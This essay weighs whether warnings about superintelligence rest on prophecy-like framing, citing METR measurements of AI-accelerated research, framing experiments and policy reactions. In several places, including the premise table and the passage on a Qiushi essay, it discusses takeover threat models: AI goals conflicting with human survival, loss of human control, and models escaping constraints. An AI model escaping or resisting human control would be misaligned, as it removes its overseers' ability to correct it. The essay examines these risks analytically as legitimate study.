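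Someone who accepts that the resemblance is evidence still has to decide how strong it is. In an example with invented figures, a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that superintelligence would put humanity at grave risk, then notices how apocalyptic the claim looks. She thinks a true claim of this kind would look apocalyptic 80% of the time, and a false one 95% of the time.

Imagine 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. Of the true ones, 80 look apocalyptic, and of the false ones, 855 do. So 80 of the 935 apocalyptic-looking claims are true, and her belief should fall from 10% to about 8.6%. In general, if *p* is the starting belief, *t* the chance that a true claim looks this way and *f* the chance that a false one does, the new belief is

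*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A second reader also starts at 10%, but thinks true claims look apocalyptic only 30% of the time and false ones 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 claims, 30 true ones and 810 false ones would then look apocalyptic, so this reader's belief should fall to about 3.6%.

The two readers agree that false prophecies nearly always look like prophecies. They disagree mainly about how often a true warning would look like one too, and the answer depends on which features they have in mind. Any true warning that a new technology could kill everyone has to mention the end of humanity, enormous power and something that nobody has yet seen. These features are almost as common in true warnings as in false ones, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. A true warning doesn't need a date just before the speaker's death, a reward for believers or the resurrection of the dead. Those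 features should count much more heavily against a claim, and they mostly belong to the paradise claim.

Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the first reader arrived at 10% by thinking about failed prophecies, she has already lowered her estimate because of the resemblance and shouldn't lower it again. The resemblance should also matter less once she has examined the argument itself, just as a surveyor's scruffy van is some evidence about the quality of a survey, but very little to someone who has checked the measurements.

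*They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), by the engineer Sean Goedecke, shows how hard this is in practice. Goedecke writes that the behaviour of current AI agents seems to vindicate many early worries that sounded like science fiction, although today's models are more humanlike than the alien minds in the old scenarios. Goedecke still finds the conclusion "too silly to credit", and explains that when a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing-sounding argument, one should pick the intuition. This policy is a sensible defence against clever arguments with hidden mistakes, but it could also have led someone in 1932 to dismiss the idea of a bomb that could destroy a city, which probably sounded silly then. It is especially weak if the intuition comes from having heard similar things in films, because then the argument is being rejected only for its resemblance to fiction.

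### The charge of faith

Critics often say that belief in the singularity is a faith, but few define the word. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, did so, and they expanded the argument with Paul Bello for *Singularity Hypotheses* a year later. A fideist is someone who believes without evidence, or against it. The chapter deals with events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time, such as the resurrection of Jesus or the arrival of superintelligence, and allows three grounds for believing in them:

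- A rationalist has a valid deductive argument from premises that are at least probable.
- An empiricist has direct perception of the thing in question, perhaps with some deduction added.
- A fideist has little or no evidence.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello then tested Chalmers's premises against these standards, beginning with the claim that people will create human-level AI. They said it isn't certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. Observation didn't support it in 2012 either, since a sharp toddler could hold a conversation better than any machine, and no machine could take a mathematical description of a simple function and write a program to compute it, as beginners do in programming classes. They doubted that the premises were even probable, because they had searched the literature for an account of what superhuman intelligence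 would be and found none.

Bringsjord had also argued, in the symposium on Chalmers's paper, that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical kind. Chalmers answered that superintelligence needn't be of another kind. Even if mice, apes and Einstein are all equivalent to ordinary computers in this technical sense, they differ enormously in intelligence, and there is no reason to think that people are near the top of the range. Vinge, replying to the 2012 chapter, offered speed as a minimal account of the missing difference: a machine that can pass for a human in conversation could be run much faster. The chapter rejects speed as a trivial difference, but a mind that did a year's thinking in a day would have a significant advantage over the people who had to compete with it.

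The definition is also too broad. By this standard, a person counts as a fideist if their best argument contains a premise that is no more likely than not, even if they examined the premise carefully and got it wrong. Such a person is mistaken, which is a different failing from faith. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion noticed that Bringsjord promised to debunk arguments for the singularity while calling its believers fideists, and wondered whether he knew what the word meant.

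Bringsjord and his two co-authors exempted believers who hold the premises as merely probable from their criticism, but said they hadn't seen such humility among people who proclaim superintelligent machines. Chalmers comes close to it, since he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at only a little over one-half and allowed centuries for the rest, a range they set aside as too long. The exemption is too generous, because a person could hold each premise as probable and still be wrong to believe the conclusion. If three premises are each 70% likely, taking the earlier ones as given, the conclusion is only 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). And someone who gives disaster a 10% chance doesn't believe it will happen, just as homeowners who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire.

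The chapter is most useful where it names observations, because these now count against its argument. Machines converse fluently and are used for professional programming. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Vinge had suspected in 2012 that machines could already come close to passing the programming test. Passing these tests doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming. But the critics relied on evidence that could change, whereas nobody could propose a similar test for a religious claim such as the resurrection of Jesus.

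Proudfoot's version of the charge is stronger but narrower. She examines the promise that people will survive as software, which depends on the assumption that a person is a pattern in a brain. Suppose that after Ann dies, engineers start two copies of her pattern at once, in two robots. If each copy is Ann, the copies are the same person, even while one is on Earth and the other is near a distant star. If neither is Ann, she didn't survive. Moravec accepted that both copies are Ann at first and become different people later, which leaves the question of how two different people can both be her.

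Proudfoot notes that Kurzweil admits a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, yet keeps the theory that implies it would. She compares this to Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false. Kurzweil also says that no objective test can show whether a machine is conscious, but he would accept an upload as conscious if it seemed so. Proudfoot compares that to Martin Luther's view that a believer should not ask whether a doctrine agrees with reason. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who commented on the chapter, thought much of this criticism was philosophers' nitpicking, because ordinary personal identity is vague too. But he agreed that a later simulation would lack the continuity that makes him the same person he was forty years ago.

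The criticism that these ideas rest on faith fits Kurzweil's hope of living on inside a machine fairly well, but a machine could be dangerous whether or not anyone can live inside it.

### Is the argument a version of Pascal's wager?

Pascal's wager, which readers recognised in Roko's basilisk, multiplies a small probability by an enormous stake. Some critics think warnings about superintelligence do the same. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, takes Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ possible future lives and asks how much a billion sacrifices would matter by comparison.

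The worry is justified on that arithmetic. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, a billion times the number of people it sacrificed, even though nobody could tell so small a reduction from none. Haldar says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are comfortable with inflicting massive suffering today for this reason. That is unfair to Bostrom, who said explicitly that he was not prescribing fanaticism, but someone who followed the arithmetic alone could justify such suffering.

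The warning doesn't depend on those future lives, though. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance that they all die comes to 80 million deaths on average. Nor is 1% a tiny probability, since few people would board an aeroplane that had a 1% chance of crashing. At one in a million, the average falls to 8,000 deaths, which would still justify some research and regulation but not extreme sacrifices. Chalmers asked for a hundred people to study the subject if the chance is 1%, which is a small request.

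The comparison with Pascal's wager is therefore apt only if the probability is minute, and nobody knows how to measure it. Rewording a survey question can shift forecasts by decades, so estimates of the probability could also be wrong by a factor of a hundred. This uncertainty is a reason to study the subject. The argument becomes a version of the wager when an advocate who can't defend 1% says that the stakes are so high that any probability is enough.

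Knowing that the stakes are enormous also doesn't tell us what to do, just as Pascal's wager gives us no way to choose between rival gods. Goedecke describes researchers who want to build superintelligence first because the winner could stop everyone else, and because they think humanity needs a well-behaved one to survive in the long run. Other people see the same danger and conclude that everyone should stop. Both sides can multiply by 10⁵⁸, so doing so can't settle the disagreement. They have to ask how each policy would change the probability of catastrophe, which depends on ordinary facts about machines, companies and governments.

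### Premises that observation can count against

Accepting a prophecy means trusting the prophet, whereas the argument about superintelligence is a chain of conditions, any of which critics can dispute. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss sceptics who say that a failure at any point in the chain "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI is already harmful and that danger grows with sophistication. This doesn't really address the objection, because AI can do harm today without ever threatening extinction. A more direct response is to check the conditions. Researchers can now measure one of them, whether AI speeds up AI research, which is necessary for Good's intelligence explosion to begin.

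This premise could have turned out to be false, and for a time it seemed to be. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when using AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a follow-up a year later, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

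By July 2026 METR was drawing a bolder conclusion from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. In all the models METR tried, a researcher's effective output more than doubled. Output grows less than code does because researchers also have to think of experiments and interpret them. In a simple economic model where coding and other work contribute equally, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. METR assumed, though, that a line of code was as good and as concise as it had been before 2025, which is a large assumption when machines can produce code so easily.

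The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

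Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

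These are real measurements, which a prophecy doesn't have. Their serious weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see, and METR says much of that data had several plausible interpretations. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

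Doubling the speed of progress isn't an explosion, either, because an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. If a laboratory that used to need a year for a certain amount of progress now needs six months, and goes on needing six months, its progress is faster but steady. METR's single estimate of the current pace can't show whether the time needed will keep shrinking.

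Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's results on a wider set of tasks, including some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If that gap persists, people will remain the bottleneck in AI research, which will delay Good's machine.

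| Premise | What would count against it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Researchers make no faster progress with AI | Supports it, mainly for well-specified tasks |
| Machines can take over the judgement that research needs | Models stay poor at choosing what to study | Mostly against it so far |
| Each gain leads to another at least as large | The acceleration levels off | Too early to tell |
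| A superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival | Far more capable systems reliably do what people want | Untested at that level |
| People could not stop it | People keep control of a system far more capable than they are | Untested |

Researchers can study the last two premises in weaker systems, but they can't be sure that the results will apply to a superintelligence. The final premise is especially hard to test, because if a full test confirmed it, the disaster would have happened. For these premises the argument still depends on reasoning about something nobody has seen, so Geraci's complaint about the leap from existing products to godlike machines is still partly justified.

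### When confidence approaches certainty

Not everyone who warns about superintelligence presents premises that readers can check. The best-known recent warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the book relies on vague theory and long parables. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the three parts is entirely about a fictional AI named Sable. Wherever the argument came from, this likeness to fiction makes it harder to check, because readers have to work out what a premise is before they can reject it.

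In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (Vox, 2025), the journalist Sigal Samuel, who trained in philosophy, makes a related criticism. Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel that his own figure was "above 95 percent". He objected even to the word "risk", since one wouldn't discuss "gravity risk" in a car heading for a cliff. Samuel found doom compelling when she read their book, but when she read people who consider AI a normal technology, she found their view compelling too. She compares the dispute to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. She concludes that each side has a worldview whose assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values all support each other, which makes a faulty part hard to spot from inside. One of the values in Yudkowsky's worldview, for example,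 is that humanity should eventually colonise the galaxies.

Having a worldview doesn't make anyone wrong, and Samuel applies the description to both camps. Her point counts most against extreme confidence, because evidence hardly moves someone who is nearly certain. Suppose researchers get a result that would be ten times as likely if superintelligence were safe as if it were deadly. Someone who started out 10% confident that it would be deadly should drop to about 1%, while someone who started at 99.5% should drop only to about 95%.

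It is also hard to see how a chain of uncertain premises could justify 99.5%. If disaster requires five things to go wrong, each has to be about 99.9% likely, given the earlier ones, for the total to reach 99.5%, and few claims about machines that don't exist deserve that much confidence.

Defenders can reply that this has the chain backwards, because survival is what requires several things to go right. Companies train AI systems without understanding the result, so perhaps someone has to find a way to give a system the right goals, confirm that it worked, keep it working as the system improves, persuade every competitor to do the same, and get all of it right the first time. If each of these has a 35% chance, given success at the earlier ones, then all five together have a chance of about 0.5%, and doom is 99.5% likely. The figures are invented, but the structure of the reply is sound.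 If any of the five were unnecessary, or if people could recover from a first mistake, the 99.5% figure would no longer follow.

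## How has the framing affected the way the risks are received?

A resemblance to films or religion may be weak evidence against an argument, but it can still change how people react to it. Commentators have claimed that the framing makes people dismiss the danger, that talk of doom distracts them from harms AI already causes, that it brings attention and money, and that it provokes a backlash. These claims partly conflict. For example, people who dismiss extinction as a film plot can't be very distracted by it, though one audience might dismiss the warning while another thinks of little else. Researchers have tested dismissal and distraction in experiments, but the claims about money and backlash depend mostly on the order of events.

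### Do people dismiss the danger because it sounds like fiction?

A good test would be to give two groups the same warning, one in plain language and the other in the language of films or scripture, and compare how seriously they took it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran a similar test on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Critics had accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using its name to scare people. In a survey that Carpenter described on the blog Duck of Minerva, 500 Americans were asked about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons, and the wording made almost no difference. One reader suggested that the comic-book label might make people take the issue less seriously, but Carpenter replied that the survey had found no sign of that either.

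In *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), Carpenter and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they already had the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the "killer robots" label changed opinion overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first.

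These people chose for themselves whether to watch science fiction, so the films may not have caused their opposition. The question-order effect is better evidence of causation, but it appeared only among the keenest fans. In any case, the fans were more worried than other people, not more dismissive. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if science fiction had not prepared them to. Young and Carpenter answer that most people probably would, because respondents who explained their fears rarely mentioned science fiction.

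Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) came closer to the argument about superintelligence in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some participants also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some both, and some neither. The text appeared with pictures of household assistants such as Alexa, friendly robots, or film villains including a Terminator, or with no pictures. Participants then rated their support for AI, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4.

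Pictures of film villains had no reliable effect on their own. But support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence. If a picture of the Terminator made people dismiss the warning, support should have gone up when the two appeared together. The effect was small, though, and the study measured support for AI rather than belief in the danger, so people could have reported less support because they found the pictures unpleasant, without believing the text.

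Longer texts can change some opinions in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make it safe. Their views did not clearly change on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the argument about superintelligence. Another 718 people read neutral articles whose wording either made AI sound human ("how they think") or did not ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference.

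*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger shift in a live audience. Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad bands. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. However, people who attend a talk based on a book with that title are unlikely to be dismissive of the risk, and Soares co-wrote the study.

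The clearest signs of dismissal come from focus groups that Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, ran in August. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants took the future dangers for conjecture or fearmongering. The second round replaced these warnings with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious describes this as "science fiction becoming science reality". The focus groups were small and had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the incident persuaded people or whether they responded differently because they heard less from Musk. Still, the result resembles the shift among AI researchers, who took the argument more seriously once the systems had changed.

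A larger test, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 campaign messages on six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers, who work for campaign and policy groups, think one reason is that films lead people to group an AI takeover with "superhero villains".

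Their test doesn't support that explanation, because they never compared a film-like warning with a plain one. They also offer other explanations, such as people's reluctance to think about death. The method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if people believe all of them. A parent who always picks the message about children may also think AI could kill everyone.

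Framing could still matter by changing how credible a warning seems. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 American participants, found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to raising people's sense of the risk. A warning that resembles a film might increase fear but lose credibility, and the two effects could cancel out. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that easily imagined stories may raise concern, as Bostrom's good-story bias would predict. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with religious wording, so the claim that words like "doom" and "salvation" put people off may be right but is still a guess.

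### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought Bostrom and Tegmark told "wonderful stories" that made their subject easy to talk about, but did not think it was necessarily the greatest risk.

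Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening sentences about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in style.

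If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should worry less about those harms than the control group does. The table gives the difference between the two groups. A plus sign means the headlines raised the rating.

| What people rated | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not reliable |
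| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not reliable | +0.07, not reliable |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not reliable |

"Not reliable" means the result could easily be due to chance, given the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so a result has to be stronger than usual to count.

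The only sign of distraction came in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a fall of 0.42. This effect narrowly missed the stricter threshold and did not recur in the third study. The paper's title is a little too confident, but the results are much closer to "no distraction" than to what the critics feared. People in every group also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, too, reading about catastrophe left people's views about AI replacing workers roughly unchanged.

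Both experiments asked individuals to rate their concerns soon after a short reading. A person can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

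Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that talk of existential risk from AI distracts policymakers from present harms. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Their main American example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models and made companies legally liable. Its stated concern was models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics said it pulled the American debate away from present problems, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Evidence of distraction would be a measure against present harms that legislators dropped because they were busy with SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues don't name one, and reviewing academic papers is not a good way to find one.

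*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument step by step. One version says that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, without either causing the other. Even if the talk did increase investment, people wouldn't necessarily have neglected present harms as a result. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract from those harms, but that objection is about lobbying and would apply even if the executives never mentioned extinction.

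In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball says the real counterargument to warnings about AI is about the framing, not the numbers. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations nobody else can understand. He was dismayed that journalists reported Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings without asking where the ideas came from. When Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", her only answer was "Wow. Oh my god."

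Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on whether it will end the world, and the interviewer could have asked Hinton how he arrived at his estimate. But the industry didn't invent the story. Butler, Turing and Good told it before the industry existed, and Bostrom was an academic when he told it. The advice to argue about framing instead of probability also sets aside the more useful question of whether the warning is true.

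### Does it bring attention and money?

Geraci thinks that promises of a technological paradise have influenced governments. His best example is from 2003, when Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, a bill on engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kurzweil told legislators that humans had not stayed on the ground or on the planet, and that "we're not staying with the limitations of biology". Concerns about human cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines entered the debate and the final text, which became law on December 3. According to Geraci, advocacy by Kurzweil and others then led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology.

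The text of the law is good evidence that legislators had heard of these ideas. The claim about money is weaker, because Geraci supports it only with the order of events. Congress had asked Kurzweil to support a bill that already had backers, and he was only one of its advocates. We would need to know how much Congress would have spent without him, and Geraci doesn't estimate this.

Geraci has better evidence of influence inside the agencies. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which wanted to make mind uploading possible. He and Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, edited the published volumes from government-sponsored conferences on improving human performance. In 2007 a congressional committee's report cited Kurzweil and the singularity, and concluded that it was "difficult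 to overestimate" what nanotechnology would mean for society. These examples all involve the paradise claim. If Kurzweil's promises did bring in money, it went to building things faster, and Geraci doesn't indicate that any of it paid for research on controlling superintelligence.

Warnings of extinction reached political leaders twenty years later. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September, as Bareis and colleagues report, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The subject also reached the White House and Downing Street, and in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A year later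 the European Commission made Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who had signed the statement, chair of a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

This influence is poor evidence that religious or fictional framing brings attention. The statement doesn't mention robots, predict a date or promise a better world. It compares AI with two dangers that governments already plan for, and its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It may have succeeded more because of those names and the novelty of ChatGPT than because of any resemblance to apocalyptic prophecy. Trippenbach and colleagues also found little sign that it interested the public for long. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

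### Has there been a backlash?

In his essay on risk, Amodei blamed the quasi-religious language of 2023 and 2024 for a reaction against the subject of AI risk. He wrote that even then a backlash was inevitable, and that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore ...". By 2025 and 2026, he said, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions, rather than concern about its risks. If he is right, polls should show public worry falling or splitting along party lines, and policy should have turned against regulation because of the way people talked about the risks.

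Polls give him little support. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. In late 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues reported that around 60% of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI, and that this figure was holding steady. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap doesn't show a decline. Other polls suggested that worry about AI's harms had fallen a little.

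*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025. People viewed AI science more negatively than science in general or climate science, and their views did not improve over the year. But opinions of AI were less politicised than opinions of climate science. This makes general gridlock look unlikely as of 2025, though there could still be a partisan split over extinction warnings, since the study asked about AI science as a whole and not about extinction.

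Changes in policy fit Amodei's account better. SB 1047 failed in 2024, and in 2025 the Trump administration issued America's AI Action Plan, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe as favouring acceleration over reducing risk. But they attribute this to the strength of the technology lobby and the administration's inclinations. Voters ranked AI low among their concerns, and when voters don't care much about an issue, organised interests usually decide it. Policy could therefore have changed in the same way even if everyone who warned about AI had described the risks in dry, statistical terms.

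Observers disagree about which way policy moved. Bareis and colleagues say the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President Vance, helped put existential risk at the centre of American policymaking. Amodei describes nearly the opposite, and he is more convincing on this point. Andreessen called people who warn about AI an "apocalypse cult", so he seems unlikely to have promoted their concerns to the White House.

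The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, endorsed Amodei's advice and said Congress had not yet taken it. Lawmakers from both parties kept asking him questions based on exaggerated claims. His example, however, was the claim that entire jobs would disappear immediately, which is neither religious nor about superintelligence. If legislators were still repeating alarming claims in January 2026, people were still listening to them.

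Later events are also hard to reconcile with the theory that alarming language discredits the subject. Coxon's posts in September 2026 were extremely alarming, but people did not ignore them. Ball, who thinks the fear is misplaced, describes a "frenzied debate and political scrambling" and suggests that the posts may have been the last straw after growing unease about AI's effects on people's lives.

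Some commentators fear a more dangerous reaction, in which people who believe the warnings turn to violence. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* asks executives to moderate their language for this reason. The nearest experimental evidence is *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), which reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. People exposed to the fiction became more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, can be justified. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not lose trust in politics. The experiments were not about AI, and saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. Still, they give some reason to think that stories about a tyrannical future affect people differently from a sober estimate of risk.

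### How governments and churches now discuss it

By autumn 2026 some politicians were treating superintelligence as a matter for legislation. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar made a narrower ban his priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in 1965, in which AI builds better AI.

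Reason's objection, as the article's title indicates, is that the bill's definitions would cover systems people already use. This is a normal complaint about a draft law, and unlike calling the bill science fiction, it can lead to a better definition. But one senator's bill is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believes, and sponsors often introduce bills they don't expect to pass.

In the same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's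 *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay does not have the force of law, and a government can publish warnings for diplomatic reasons, but it is hard to explain the essay as a product of Silicon Valley's subculture or the work of people who want to be uploaded.

Pope Leo XIV has mostly discussed AI as a practical and moral matter, though churches might seem the likeliest institutions to hear the argument about superintelligence as prophecy. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent Warning Cites Landmark AI Teaching* (November 2026). On October 30 he warned a group of AI scientists against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them, Catholic World News reports in *Pope Offers Scientists 5 Considerations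 in Guiding AI's Development*. He wanted humans to keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

Although the speaker was the Pope, little in that list is religious. The point about responsibility resembles Bareis and colleagues' objection to treating AI as an agent with a will of its own. The Pope was speaking about the use of force and legal responsibility, which would matter even if machines never became more capable than they are now, so he was not endorsing the argument about superintelligence.

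The Pope's approach makes it harder to use "religious" as the opposite of "sober", because he is religious by any definition and was asking for oversight and institutions. Lanier thought there was nothing to debate if the argument was really religion, and Amodei contrasted quasi-religious thinking with realistic, pragmatic discussion. But Amodei objects to certainty without evidence, which people can have with or without a religion. Geraci could still be right that Kurzweil's books follow an apocalyptic pattern, even if a real church prefers to talk about legal responsibility.

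Religious people are generally not drawn to the promise of an AI paradise. Bingaman and colleagues cite national surveys in which less religious Americans view AI more positively than religious ones do. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were serving as a substitute faith, since people who already have a religion don't need another. But religious Americans may also differ from others in age, education and politics, all of which are related to opinions of AI.

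In September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned, the evangelical magazine Christianity Today published Russell Moore's (2026) essay *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. Its summary says the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks, "Why does no one care?" This overstates how widely they agree, since Zuckerberg, for one, has mocked rivals for acting as if they were creating God. But the title separates the question of whether the people giving the warning are likeable from the question of whether the warning is true, which many critics of the argument have confused.
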